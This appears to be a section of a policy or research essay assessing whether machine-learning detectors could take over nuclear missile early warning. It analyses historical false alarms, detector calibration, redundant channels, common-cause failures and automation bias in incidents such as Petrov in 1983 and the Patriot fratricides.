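Even if every shift were a quiet one with six missiles, the crews at Buckley would see several thousand launches a year. A supporter of automation can argue that a nuclear attack would consist mostly of similar launches, since a missile burns the same fuel and climbs the same way whether its warhead is armed or a dummy. A detector that reliably finds test launches should therefore find most of the individual missiles in an attack. Recent wars have added examples of many missiles in the air at once, fired by attackers trying to get them past defences.

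This argument works well for finding missiles but less well for recognising an attack. Nobody has recorded hundreds of plumes rising together from Russian silo fields, and in a real attack some of the satellites might already have stopped working. The missiles in recent wars were mostly shorter-range weapons, and crews reported them under the looser standard for theatre warning. A nuclear attack could also begin with one missile or a new type of weapon, and then the detector would have neither familiar parts nor large numbers to rely on.

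SpaceNews' *Fusion engine for missile warning lacks a government dataset* (March 2026), by Debra Werner, describes a problem with sharing data. Devin Elder of Northrop Grumman told a conference that some government agencies have sensors that could help with missile defence, but do not want to share their raw data. He blamed secrecy rules, legal boundaries between agencies and bureaucracy. According to Via Satellite (2026), which covered the same panel, he thought the obstacle was more political or bureaucratic than technical. He did not say that there was no dataset for training an AI, although the SpaceNews headline seems to suggest that developers lack even ordinary data.

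Still, the problem Elder described would affect a learned detector. He said some agencies prefer to release finished products they can stand behind. These leave out the doubtful signals that analysts rejected, and a detector needs many of those to learn to tell a launch from something that only looks like one. Paul Wloszek of L3Harris, another contractor, added that companies had interpreted data standards differently even within infrared sensing. A program trained on one supplier's data might therefore meet slightly different data from another. Both men work for companies that sell missile-defence equipment, but neither had an obvious commercial reason to invent this difficulty.

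### The Moon over Thule

The radars at Thule, in Greenland, were the first part of BMEWS to enter service. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force history, reports that the Air Force's 1957 requirement called for a system that would aim for 100 per cent reliability and reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena. Each search radar sent out two fans of pulses, one at 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7 degrees.

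On 5 October 1960, days after Thule began operating, the Moon rose through the lower fan of its radar beams and set off alarm level five at NORAD, the highest at the time. It reached the upper fan 20 minutes later, much too slowly for a missile. A radar measures distance by timing its echoes, and an echo from the Moon takes about two and a half seconds to return. By then the radar has sent more pulses, and a computer that matches the echo to one of them will place the object a few thousand miles away instead of about 240,000.

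*The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) says that the system reported an attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, and that its designers had not considered the problem. Wright notes that accounts of the reaction differ, and some describe a "sense of panic". Ray reports that staff treated the alarm as false because the computer had not predicted any impacts. Ray wrote within a few years of the event, but for the service that ran the radars. *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (National Security Archive, 2012) also says that people quickly understood the alarm was false.

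The staff had two advantages that later crews might not have. Thule did not become fully automatic until 31 January 1961, nearly four months after the alarm, according to NORAD's historical summary for early 1961. The staff could also see that the alarm was at its highest level while the list of expected impacts was empty. They would have missed this contradiction if they had received only a verdict. However, the site had no tracking radar. Planners had wanted tracking radars, partly to reduce false alarms, but money was short and builders did not finish the first one at Thule until July 1961.

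Engineers soon stopped Moon echoes from reaching the computer, but maintenance equipment and vehicles near the radar reflectors then caused new false alarms, and later satellites and their fragments did too. By July 1961 engineers had fixed the satellite problem at Thule and at Clear, the second BMEWS site. That fix did not protect a different kind of radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon. In October 1979 the Mount Hebo radar registered a space object as a submarine-launched missile, which led to a threat assessment conference, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. This is hard to reconcile with Marsh's statement that the sensor sites had no sign of a launch in any of the six conferences she counted.

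Anticipating a problem does not always prevent it. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that Soviet engineers chose satellite orbits that made reflected light less likely to look like a launch, but sunlight caused the alarm that Petrov rejected in 1983.

All these systems used hand-written rules, and the experienced engineers behind them failed to list everything their sensors would register. This does not show that learned detectors are worse, but developers collecting training examples face the same difficulty and may find a repair harder. They could put a hand-written Moon filter in front of the detector, as the BMEWS engineers did. If they retrained it with Moon echoes instead, they would have to check that its response to something else had not changed.

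### The balloons below the speed filter

In February 2023 American fighters shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina. NORAD had detected that balloon but missed earlier ones. *Chinese surveillance balloons during Trump, early Biden admin not spotted by NORAD* (Martinez and Seyler, 2023) quotes General VanHerck telling reporters, "We did not detect those threats." *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command* (Erickson, 2023) reports four earlier balloons, three during the Trump administration and one under President Biden.

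VanHerck explained at a second briefing that radars use "velocity gates" to discard slow-moving objects, because operators would otherwise see far more clutter (transcript republished by Erickson, 2023, as *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs*). A balloon drifts at the speed of the wind, so these filters can also remove it. Lieutenant-General Alain Pelletier, NORAD's deputy commander, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that NORAD had set its sensors to look for long-range aircraft and cruise missiles (openparliament.ca).

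NORAD then analysed its data on the balloon and changed the filters to register smaller and slower objects. Fighters shot down three more objects in three days. VanHerck said he considered none of them a military threat, and officials could not say what they were. On CNN (2023), the White House spokesman John Kirby gave one explanation for the extra sightings: "We're looking for more." Pelletier acknowledged that the new setting might cause more false contacts, since radar can pick up birds and perhaps dust in the wind. Glesby (2023), in *NORAD's Aerospace Warning Mission*, asks why NORAD had not made the change earlier.

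Machine learning might have helped here, but only if the developers had chosen the right training data and labels. A detector trained on data that had already passed through the filter might never have received the balloon's echo, and one trained on raw data with all slow objects labelled as clutter would have learned to ignore balloons more reliably than the old filter did.

Intelligence agencies were the first to find the earlier balloons, VanHerck told reporters in remarks quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine. NORAD could not have learned of its misses from its own screens, and the same would be true of an AI with sole responsibility. A false alarm becomes obvious when no missile lands, but a miss that causes no immediate damage can stay hidden for years unless somebody else is looking.

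### Why a high score can be wrong

Forecast International recommends that an AI for identifying missiles should rate its own confidence, perhaps as a simple percentage, and have back-ups. The percentage would be useful for familiar events. For unfamiliar ones it can be misleading, as a very simple detector shows. Assume that the detector measures only brightness, *x*, and calculates the probability of a launch as

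*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2(*x* − 5)))

In the detector's training data, harmless events have a brightness of about 2 and launches about 8. The formula separates them well, giving the harmless events a 0.25 per cent probability of being a launch and the launches 99.75 per cent. If a fuel depot then explodes with a brightness of 20, higher than anything in the training data, the detector calculates a probability within one part in a trillion of certainty. This is higher than for any launch in the training data, because the explosion is further from the dividing line. The detector would also give a real missile with an unusually dim plume, at brightness 2, a probability of 0.25 per cent.

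Modern networks are far more complicated, but many end with a similar formula. A detector that can output only "launch" or "no launch" has to divide its confidence between the two, even when neither describes the event well. Developers can test whether a score is calibrated, which means that nine in ten events scored at 90 per cent are launches. But the result applies only to events like those in the test. Nobody can check whether a 90 per cent probability of nuclear attack is calibrated, because there are no attacks to compare it with.

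Opponents make this worse because they do not choose their actions at random. A detector's average error rate on natural scenes measures how well it copes with weather, fires and ordinary launches, but an enemy would look for the cases in which it fails and might wait for a crisis to exploit them. Via Satellite reported that Robin Dickey of Slingshot Aerospace, which tracks objects in space, warned the March 2026 panel that an adversary might want to "mess with" a missile-defence system it knew about. bidt's *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence* notes that attackers might also feed in false data. Keeping the detector's design secret would make an enemy's work harder, but it would also exclude some of the independent experts who might find its weaknesses first.

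### How supporters could answer

Simulation is the most direct way to make up for the shortage of examples. Engineers understand how rockets burn and fly, so they can simulate attacks from many places, in many sizes and with some sensors missing. *SWAN* notes that simulated images are cheap to make in large numbers. Engineers might train a detector on a million simulated attacks before it entered service, far more than any crew could rehearse.

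Engineers can simulate only what they have thought of, and in 1957 the list included meteors but not the Moon. If every attack in the training data is simulated and every harmless event is real, the program can also score perfectly by learning to tell simulated images from real ones. It would then classify a real attack as harmless because it looked real. Developers can reduce this risk by inserting simulated missiles into real recordings and adding simulated harmless events, so that signs of simulation no longer reveal which events are attacks. They could also reserve wartime recordings for testing, which would show whether a program trained on simulated salvos can recognise real ones.

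Another reply is anomaly detection, in which a program learns what is normal and flags whatever is not, so it needs no examples of attacks. *Applying Deep Learning to Anomaly Detection of Russian Satellite Activity* (2025) tries a version of this on a related problem, looking for unusual satellite behaviour before military action. An anomaly detector might well have flagged the Moon rising slowly through the radar fans, or a large object drifting at the speed of the wind.

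But an anomaly detector's flag means only that an event is unusual, and most unusual events are not attacks. A person or another system then has to find out what the event is. Anomaly detection is therefore much more useful in a shared system than in a machine working alone. A machine with sole responsibility would have to either raise an alarm about an unfamiliar event, which would cause false alarms, or ignore it, which would cause missed attacks.

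Silent trials beside the existing system are the best protection against surprises that recur often. A false alarm caused by the Moon would have shown up in a trial within weeks. Trials protect much less against rare surprises. Suppose there are ten harmless causes of false alarms, each of which occurs on average once in 50 years. A ten-year trial would have an 18 per cent chance, or 1 − e^(−0.2), of exposing any given one, so on average it would expose about two of the ten. Fixing those two perfectly would reduce the combined false alarm rate only from 0.2 a year to about 0.16.

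### What ten quiet years would prove

A detector that raised no false alarm in a ten-year trial would look impressive, but the result is weaker than it sounds. The upper limit of about 3/*T* a year comes from setting e^(−*rT*), the chance of no false alarm in *T* years at an average rate of *r* a year, to 5 per cent. For a ten-year trial:

e^(−10*r*) = 0.05, so *r* = ln(20) ÷ 10 ≈ 0.3

The true rate could therefore be as high as 0.3 a year, or about one false alarm every three years and four months. At that rate, if there were one real attack every 1,000 years, about one alarm in 300 would be true. If the detector raised a single false alarm during the trial, the upper limit would rise to about 0.47 a year.

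The trial would provide even less information about misses, because with no attack in ten years the detector would have no chance to miss one. Evaluators could insert simulated attacks into the live data. If the detector caught 3,000 in a row, they could be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than about one in 1,000 attacks of the kind they had simulated. That figure would not apply to a kind of attack they had not thought to simulate.

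They could at least estimate the chance that the next alarm will have an entirely new cause. A method named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing does this by counting the causes that have appeared exactly once. If the detector raised 200 minor alarms during the trial, and six of them had a cause that never recurred, the chance is roughly 6 in 200, or 3 per cent. The estimate holds only while conditions stay the same. A war, a new kind of missile, or an opponent who had been waiting for the right moment would change them.

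The equipment changes as well. Space Systems Command, which buys satellites and ground systems for the US Space Force, is replacing the ground system for missile warning with one called FORGE, which must handle data from both old and future satellites. When new sensors arrive or developers retrain the detector, the earlier trial applies to a somewhat different system, so a detector retrained every year would never complete a ten-year trial. Evaluators can replay old recordings through the new software, but they have no such recordings from a new sensor.

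## Single points of failure and what a second channel adds

The two best-documented false alarms in American missile warning, in November 1979 and June 1980, came from equipment that handled data from satellites and radars. The sensors worked normally and registered no attack, so a detector that never made a mistake would not have prevented the alarms. Officers could tell that the reports were false because some of the sensor data also reached them by another route.

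### How the data reached the commanders

Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the 1980 alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes a network with four command posts. NORAD's computers, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, analysed data from every warning sensor and sent the results to Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and that centre's alternate in Maryland.

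The infrared satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, also sent their data directly to all four posts. An officer at SAC therefore had two separate displays of a submarine missile attack, one calculated from the direct data and one from NORAD. The remaining sensors, including the BMEWS radars that would track missiles from Soviet territory, reported only to NORAD, which made Cheyenne Mountain a single point of failure for their data.

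NORAD's computer system, 427M, had 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. One part of the system processed missile warnings, another tracked satellites, and a third carried messages between NORAD and the outside world. GAO called this third part the "single most critical element". It had two computers, one handling live data and the other serving as a backup.

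### November 1979: a simulated attack on the live displays

On 9 November 1979, test data simulating a Soviet missile attack entered the live warning computers. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) gave President Carter the official account. In it, Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote that NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Simulated attacks are meant to look real, and the staff could not immediately tell that this one was false.

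The system then automatically sent the erroneous warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as it was designed to do. Screens in different places showed the same warning, but all of them were repeating the output of one computer.

Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the sensors' direct data did not match NORAD's display. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had detected no missiles. Brown says officers dismissed the threat in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says the test data ran for three minutes and officers dismissed the threat in eight. By then, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him on board.

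Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because nobody could explain how the test software had reached the live display. After a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

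To keep test data from entering the live system again, NORAD spent $16 million on a separate centre for testing software. But before the centre opened, test data caused a false alarm elsewhere. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980) records that in March 1980, during a trial of a Pave Paws radar not yet in service, the system treated a simulated target as real and NORAD called a conference.

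### June 1980: zeros that became twos

NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A device called a multiplexer assembled them after the main computer finished its analysis. In June 1980, a faulty chip in the multiplexer began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

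At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose officers had no sign of a launch. They also had no display of their own outgoing messages, so they couldn't see what SAC was seeing. SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft and told them to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and soon the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles too. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off before the alert ended.

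Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why officers concluded within minutes that the data were false. The direct feeds from the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. In November 1979, the test data had looked like a plausible attack and reached every post in the same form, so the direct feeds mattered much more. A future fault could produce equally convincing data.

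Three days later, NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warnings returned. SAC's crews started their engines again. The National Security Archive reports that the suspected chip did not fail in further tests. A task force of outside experts still considered it the probable cause, according to Pentagon testimony in the House Committee on Government Operations' *Failures of the North American Air Defense Command's (NORAD) Attack Warning Systems* (1981).

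NORAD changed the line-check messages so that they no longer resembled attack warnings. It also added checks for corrupted messages and a display of what it was sending to the other posts. SAC had previously told its duty officer to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. It now told the officer to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data first, under most conditions. This change needed no new sensor because SAC already had the second channel.

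GAO told Congress in 1985 that false events were still occurring after these repairs. NORAD spokesmen had told Hart and Goldwater that computers or communications equipment might send false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of such incidents before June 1980.

More accurate missile detection by an AI would probably not have prevented the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. An AI in NORAD's main computer in 1979 would have received data designed to resemble an attack, and might have been correct to interpret the data that way. In 1980, it could have correctly found no attack, but the multiplexer could still have changed the result as it was sent out. Giving an AI sole responsibility would also deprive commanders of the direct feeds that exposed both errors.

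### Two good sensors and one processor

A short calculation shows how much one shared part can matter. Suppose a warning system has two sensors, either of which can detect an attack on its own, and both feed one processor. Each of the three parts works 99.9 per cent of the time, and they fail independently.

Each sensor is out of service for 0.001 × 8,760 hours, or nearly nine hours a year. Both are out together for only 0.001 × 0.001 of the year, or about 32 seconds. But the processor is also out for nearly nine hours a year, and neither sensor is any use during that time. The whole system is therefore available for:

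(1 − 0.001²) × 0.999 ≈ 99.9 per cent of the time

The warning system, which has two sensors and one processor, is down for about 8.8 hours a year. A third sensor would reduce that by about half a minute, while a second, independent processor would reduce it to about one minute a year.

The result changes if the rules require both sensors to confirm an attack. All three parts must then work at once, and the system cannot confirm anything for about 26 hours a year. A country that insists on two kinds of evidence needs a rule for what to do when one kind is unavailable.

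These figures cover only outages, which are usually obvious. NORAD's computers were running during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, so those errors would not have counted as downtime.

### Either channel, or both?

Whether a second channel reduces false alarms depends on how the two work together. If either channel can raise an alarm alone, the country will miss fewer attacks but have more false alarms. Requiring both to agree reduces false alarms but causes more missed attacks.

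The table compares the rules under several assumptions. Attacks occur at a rate of one in 1,000 years, as in the earlier Bayes calculation. Each channel detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises 0.1 false alarms a year. Each also repeats 1 per cent of another channel's false alarms, since a second sensor may sometimes misread the same event. The channels are otherwise independent.

| Rule | Attacks missed | False alarms a year | Chance that an alarm is true |
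|---|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Either of two may raise an alarm | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.5% |
| Both of two must agree | 2 in 100 | 0.001 | 50% |
| Any two of three must agree | 3 in 10,000 | 0.003 | 25% |

When both channels must agree, true alarms occur at a rate of 0.001 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.00098 a year, and false alarms at 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001 a year. The chance that an alarm is true is therefore 0.00098 ÷ (0.00098 + 0.001), or about 50 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for one channel. However, the country misses about twice as many attacks as it would with one channel.

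A two-out-of-three rule avoids most of that drawback. It misses far fewer attacks than one channel does, and its alarms are much more believable. The NORAD procedure that Blair describes also required two out of three, but one of the three inputs was strategic intelligence. If the intelligence already pointed to an attack during a crisis, an alarm from either sensor would be enough to satisfy the rule. Using the figures in the table, false alarms would then rise from 0.003 a year to about 0.2.

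The voting rule can also vary with the action, as the standard of evidence does for the American conferences. A warning from either sensor could be enough to send bomber crews to their aircraft, while officers would need warnings from both before telling the president that an attack is under way. This requires the warning system to report each channel separately.

### When one fault reaches both channels

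Two false alarms with unrelated causes would hardly ever coincide. If two channels each produced a false alarm at random about once every ten years, two would occur within ten minutes of each other about once in 2.6 million years. When two channels report the same false attack, people should therefore suspect that both failed for the same reason, which engineers call common-cause failure.

In November 1961, Strategic Air Command (SAC) lost all contact with NORAD and the early warning radars. According to a list of mishaps published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a disarmament group, a motor had overheated at a relay station in Colorado that every line passed through. The lines followed several routes, including commercial telephone circuits, so losing them all at once looked like either a coincidence or an enemy attack, and SAC's bomber crews started their engines.

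Common causes can undo most of the benefit of a second channel. Suppose that a tenth of the first channel's false alarms come from faults that always affect the second channel too. Of the 0.1 false alarms a year, these account for 0.01. The second channel repeats 1 per cent of the other 0.09, which adds 0.0009. The chance that an alarm confirmed by both channels is true becomes:

0.00098 ÷ (0.00098 + 0.01 + 0.0009) ≈ 8 per cent

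| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Chance that a confirmed alarm is true |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 33% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% |
| Half | 2% |
| All | 1% |

Improving the second sensor until it never repeated an unrelated false alarm would raise the figure only from 8 per cent to about 9. A third channel that shared the same faults would not raise it further, and would cause more misses if all three had to agree. The only effective remedy is to separate the channels so that they do not share faults.

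Two channels can miss an attack for the same reason. Suppose each channel misses one attack in 100 and either can raise an alarm. If their misses are independent, both will miss one attack in 10,000. If a tenth of the first channel's misses come from a fault that also blinds the second, both will miss about one in 900. An enemy would look for such a fault, since disabling one shared computer is easier than deceiving both a satellite and a radar.

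### Separate programs that fail together

Engineers have long hoped that if separate teams write the same program, their versions will fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple missile-defence problem. Each version had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and had to pass 200 tests before the experimenters accepted it.

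Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million inputs. Of these versions, 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9 per cent of the time, including six that never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as you would expect from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. Different programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult and sometimes made equivalent mistakes.

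The experiment shows that nobody can assume that multiplying two programs' failure rates gives the correct chance that both will fail. A vote among several versions can still be more reliable than one version, even when some of their failures coincide. The programmers were students and the problem was small, so the tenfold figure may not apply to professional warning software. But professionals who work from one specification also share its omissions, as the BMEWS designers did when they failed to account for the Moon.

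Learned detectors have additional ways to fail together. Two companies could use different kinds of network but train them on the same recordings with the same labels. If analysts had labelled every slow object as clutter, both networks would learn to classify balloons as clutter. If the recordings included no examples of a certain kind of fire, both networks might mistake it for a launch.

Developers could give each program separate recordings and have different analysts label them. This would make shared labelling errors less likely, but examples of unusual events are scarce, and each program would learn from fewer of them. Dividing the data by sensor type might work better. One program would receive only infrared data and another only radar data, and each would send its own report to the command post. Both programs could still be built on the same faulty software library or the same mistaken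 assumption about what an attack looks like, but a misleading heat signal would not directly affect the radar program.

A single AI that combines the two kinds of data may lose this benefit even if both sensors work perfectly. It might learn to rely almost entirely on infrared data because they arrive first. It could then still report an attack when the radar data contradicted this, and officers would believe that both sensors had contributed. Developers could check for this by removing the radar data from test cases or replacing them with data showing no missiles. If the AI's verdict hardly ever changed, the radar would not be serving as a second check.

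Independence also has a practical drawback, because separate programs sometimes disagree. In 1985, GAO found that NORAD's computers and those at other command posts did not process data identically. If they gave different pictures of a real attack, officers might lose time working out which to believe. But if all the computers ran identical software, they could repeat the same error.

### Sagan's objection to adding more safeguards

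Scott Sagan questions whether more redundancy always makes a system safer. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he treats the alarms of 1979 and 1980 as "normal accidents", the kind to expect from complicated, closely connected systems. According to the National Security Archive, he criticised defence officials for blaming cheap chips and individual mistakes and for being slow to recognise problems in the design of the command system.

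Sagan developed the argument in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which is about protecting nuclear facilities. Extra safeguards can make a system more complicated and introduce new common causes of failure. People may neglect a task because they assume someone else is doing it, and an organisation that feels safer may take greater risks.

The NORAD alarms fit the first part of his argument well. Test data, which are supposed to make warning software more reliable, caused the 1979 alarm, and the false missile counts in 1980 arrived in line-check messages meant to reveal broken communications.

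In the 1960s, the American military had three ways to learn whether its radar base at Thule, Greenland, was under attack: direct radio, a detector for nuclear explosions, and a radio link through a B-52 bomber flying nearby. In January 1968 the bomber, which was carrying nuclear weapons, caught fire and crashed seven miles from the base. The conventional explosives in the weapons went off without causing a nuclear explosion. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's list, which draws on Sagan's book, points out that a nuclear explosion could have cut both radio links and triggered the detector. All three channels would then have indicated an attack on Thule, when the actual cause was the crash of the bomber used for one of them.

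The risk of complacency is harder to measure, but warning did affect how the United States kept its bombers. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told Carter that warning had become good enough to keep nuclear-armed bombers on the ground instead of in the air. The crews then had to prepare for take-off after any missile warning, however unlikely, so better warning had made the bomber force more dependent on it. But the change ended the flights that had led to the Thule accident, so it is not a clear example of an organisation taking more risk because it felt safer.

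The reply to Sagan is that other safeguards caught these errors. After the 1979 alarm, Brown wrote that redundant warning paths had "provided the basis for correct decisions", in the memo that Odom and colleagues passed to Carter. Scholars of "high-reliability organisations", such as Todd La Porte, also argue that overlapping checks are one reason aircraft carriers and air traffic control have few serious accidents for such dangerous work. Even an airborne bomber helped in 1961, when SAC lost its lines and reached a B-52 flying near Thule, whose crew contacted the base and confirmed that there had been no attack.

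Good evidence supports both arguments, but Sagan's is not a reason to rely on a machine alone. Removing the direct sensor feeds would have simplified the 1979 system but also removed the quickest way to discover that the alarm was false. His argument is more persuasive as advice about which channels to add. Equipment that sends messages into the main warning system can create new false alarms there. A separate display of satellite data cannot corrupt NORAD's messages, although people may misread it or stop looking at it. A few well-separated channels are therefore likely to be safer than a larger number that share computers, power and communications lines.

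### How to tell whether two channels are independent

Evaluators could begin by tracing both channels from the sensor to the commander's screen and listing everything they share, including power supplies, relay stations, clocks, software, maintenance staff and training data. In 1961, separate telephone lines all passed through one building, which a diagram of the lines would have needed to show. After the 1980 alarms, engineers inspected more than 400 circuits in 427M, with over 3,000 wires, and found mistakes in both the wiring and its documentation. GAO found in 1981 that Cheyenne Mountain's most important computers still lacked an uninterruptible power supply, and adding a backup computer on the same circuit would not have fixed that.

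Evaluators should also introduce faults in a copy of the system that is not connected to commanders on duty. They could feed in a simulated attack, corrupt an outgoing message or send false data from one sensor. For each fault, they would record whether another channel contradicted the false report and whether an officer could see the contradiction. This would test for the kinds of failure that occurred in 1979 and 1980, but NORAD had trouble reproducing the 1979 failure, which suggests that some real faults are hard to imitate.

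Minor false alarms would provide direct evidence of how often the channels fail together. If the second channel repeated none of 300 false alarms from the first, evaluators could be 95 per cent confident that it repeats fewer than about 1 per cent, the figure used for the 50 per cent result above. Marsh counted 255 conferences on possible threats in 1983, so at that rate 300 cases would take about 14 months to collect. Independence could therefore be measured much faster than the rate of serious false alarms, which might take thousands of years. But most minor alarms have ordinary causes such as reflected sunlight, and a second channel that doesn't repeat those alarms may still share a computer fault with the first.

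Two learned detectors need to be tested on the same difficult events to see how often they make the same mistakes. Suppose evaluators give both detectors 10,000 harmless events, and each wrongly reports an attack in 100 of them. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on the same event about once (10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01). If this happened 30 times instead, the second detector would repeat 30 per cent of the first one's false alarms. If there were also one real attack for every 10,000 harmless events, and both detectors caught it, an alarm that both confirmed would have about a 3 per cent chance of being true. The evaluators would need to choose the events without help from either developer, and to run a separate test with simulated attacks to measure how often both detectors miss the same one.

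## Whether human operators are an independent check

A duty crew and its machine can make the same mistake, just as two programs can. If the crew sees only the machine's report, the crew's approval adds almost no evidence. Stanislav Petrov, the best-known person to stop a false alarm, had little evidence besides the report, but he had some knowledge that the computer lacked.

### The night of 26 September 1983

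Lieutenant Colonel Petrov commanded a bunker south of Moscow where officers checked warnings from the Soviet Union's new early warning satellites. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstruct what happened there shortly after midnight. A satellite called Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 km up, viewing the American missile fields at a grazing angle. Its designers had chosen that angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the reflected sunlight. But near the autumn equinox, the Sun, the satellite and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana lined up, and high clouds over the base probably reflected sunlight into the infrared sensor. As different clouds caught the light, the number of launches the computer reported rose from one to five.

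The role of the clouds is inferred from the geometry. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite over the Atlantic to watch the same missile fields from a second angle, which supports the inference.

Petrov could not immediately check the satellite warning against radar. Soviet radars gave leaders at most 15 minutes of warning, and the satellites were supposed to extend this to about 30, so a real attack would not have appeared on radar for roughly the first 15 minutes. Physics Today notes that the radars showed nothing unusual, but this became evidence of a false alarm only after that time had passed.

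Petrov expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellite system. If, to use invented figures, only one real attack in 50 would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few, a report of five missiles would reduce the odds of an attack by a factor of 25. In the earlier crisis example, where an alarm had a 55 per cent chance of being true, the chance would fall to about 5 per cent. Engineers could write this rule into a program if they thought of it beforehand, but a well-founded doubt about the equipment itself would be harder to program.

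People disagree about how much depended on Petrov. Forden and colleagues write that he took no action, while in the better-known version he telephoned his superiors to say the alarm was false. His account suggests that General Staff officers were calling him for more information, so the computer may already have sent them the alarm. Several higher command posts would also have assessed it. On one reading of Soviet plans, leaders would have launched missiles only after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and a satellite warning could at most have led them to prepare their forces. If so, other people or procedures would probably have stopped the error later. But Petrov did not know that, and if he had confirmed the alarm, others would have found it harder to reject.

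### What one success can show

Petrov's decision shows that an officer can reject a convincing false alarm, but not how often officers would. If only one officer in 20 would have rejected it, there was still a 5 per cent chance that such an officer would be on duty. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, this single case therefore rules out only rejection rates below 5 per cent.

Successes are also more likely to become famous. If another officer had wrongly confirmed an alarm that radar crews then dismissed, he and his superiors would have had little reason to publicise it. Nobody outside the Russian military can say how many such cases there were.

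The American record is better evidence because Marsh's table includes routine cases as well as famous ones. None of the 999 conferences on possible threats between 1977 and 1983 led to a conference with the president. If those cases were typical, one could be 95 per cent confident that the process lets through fewer than about 0.3 per cent of false alarms. But many of the cases were probably easy. The figure is also for the whole process, in which officers could telephone the sensor sites and compare several sources, so it does not apply to a crew that receives only a machine's assessment.

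### Two friendly aircraft and an airliner

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* says the aircraft had been wrongly identified as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. UPI's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown* (2004) reports that eleven days later a Patriot shot down a US Navy F-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot.

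In the Tornado case, the Patriot system misclassified the aircraft and the crew acted on the mistake. Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defence rules and that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004). The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which should have answered a coded radio signal, had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that it had seemed normal to the aircrew, and that the British investigation also criticised Patriot's classification criteria, firing doctrine and training. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators concluded the Patriot crew had followed its procedures.

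FlightGlobal says the battery was operating in "autonomous mode" and connects this with its communications equipment. The phrase probably means that the battery had no link to other units, not that it fired without a person's approval. If so, the crew had only the same radar track and missing IFF reply as the machine, so the crew's approval was not an independent check.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) traces the problem to how the Army used Patriot. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, and critics said its training relied too much on rote drills. In some of the 2003 friendly-fire incidents, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode that required a person to approve the shot, and the person approved it. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also found fault with the displays and software, so the interface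 contributed to the errors too, although less detail is available about the F-18 than about the Tornado.

The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite kind of error in July 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and the crew had received warnings of a possible attack. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the ship's AEGIS combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending.

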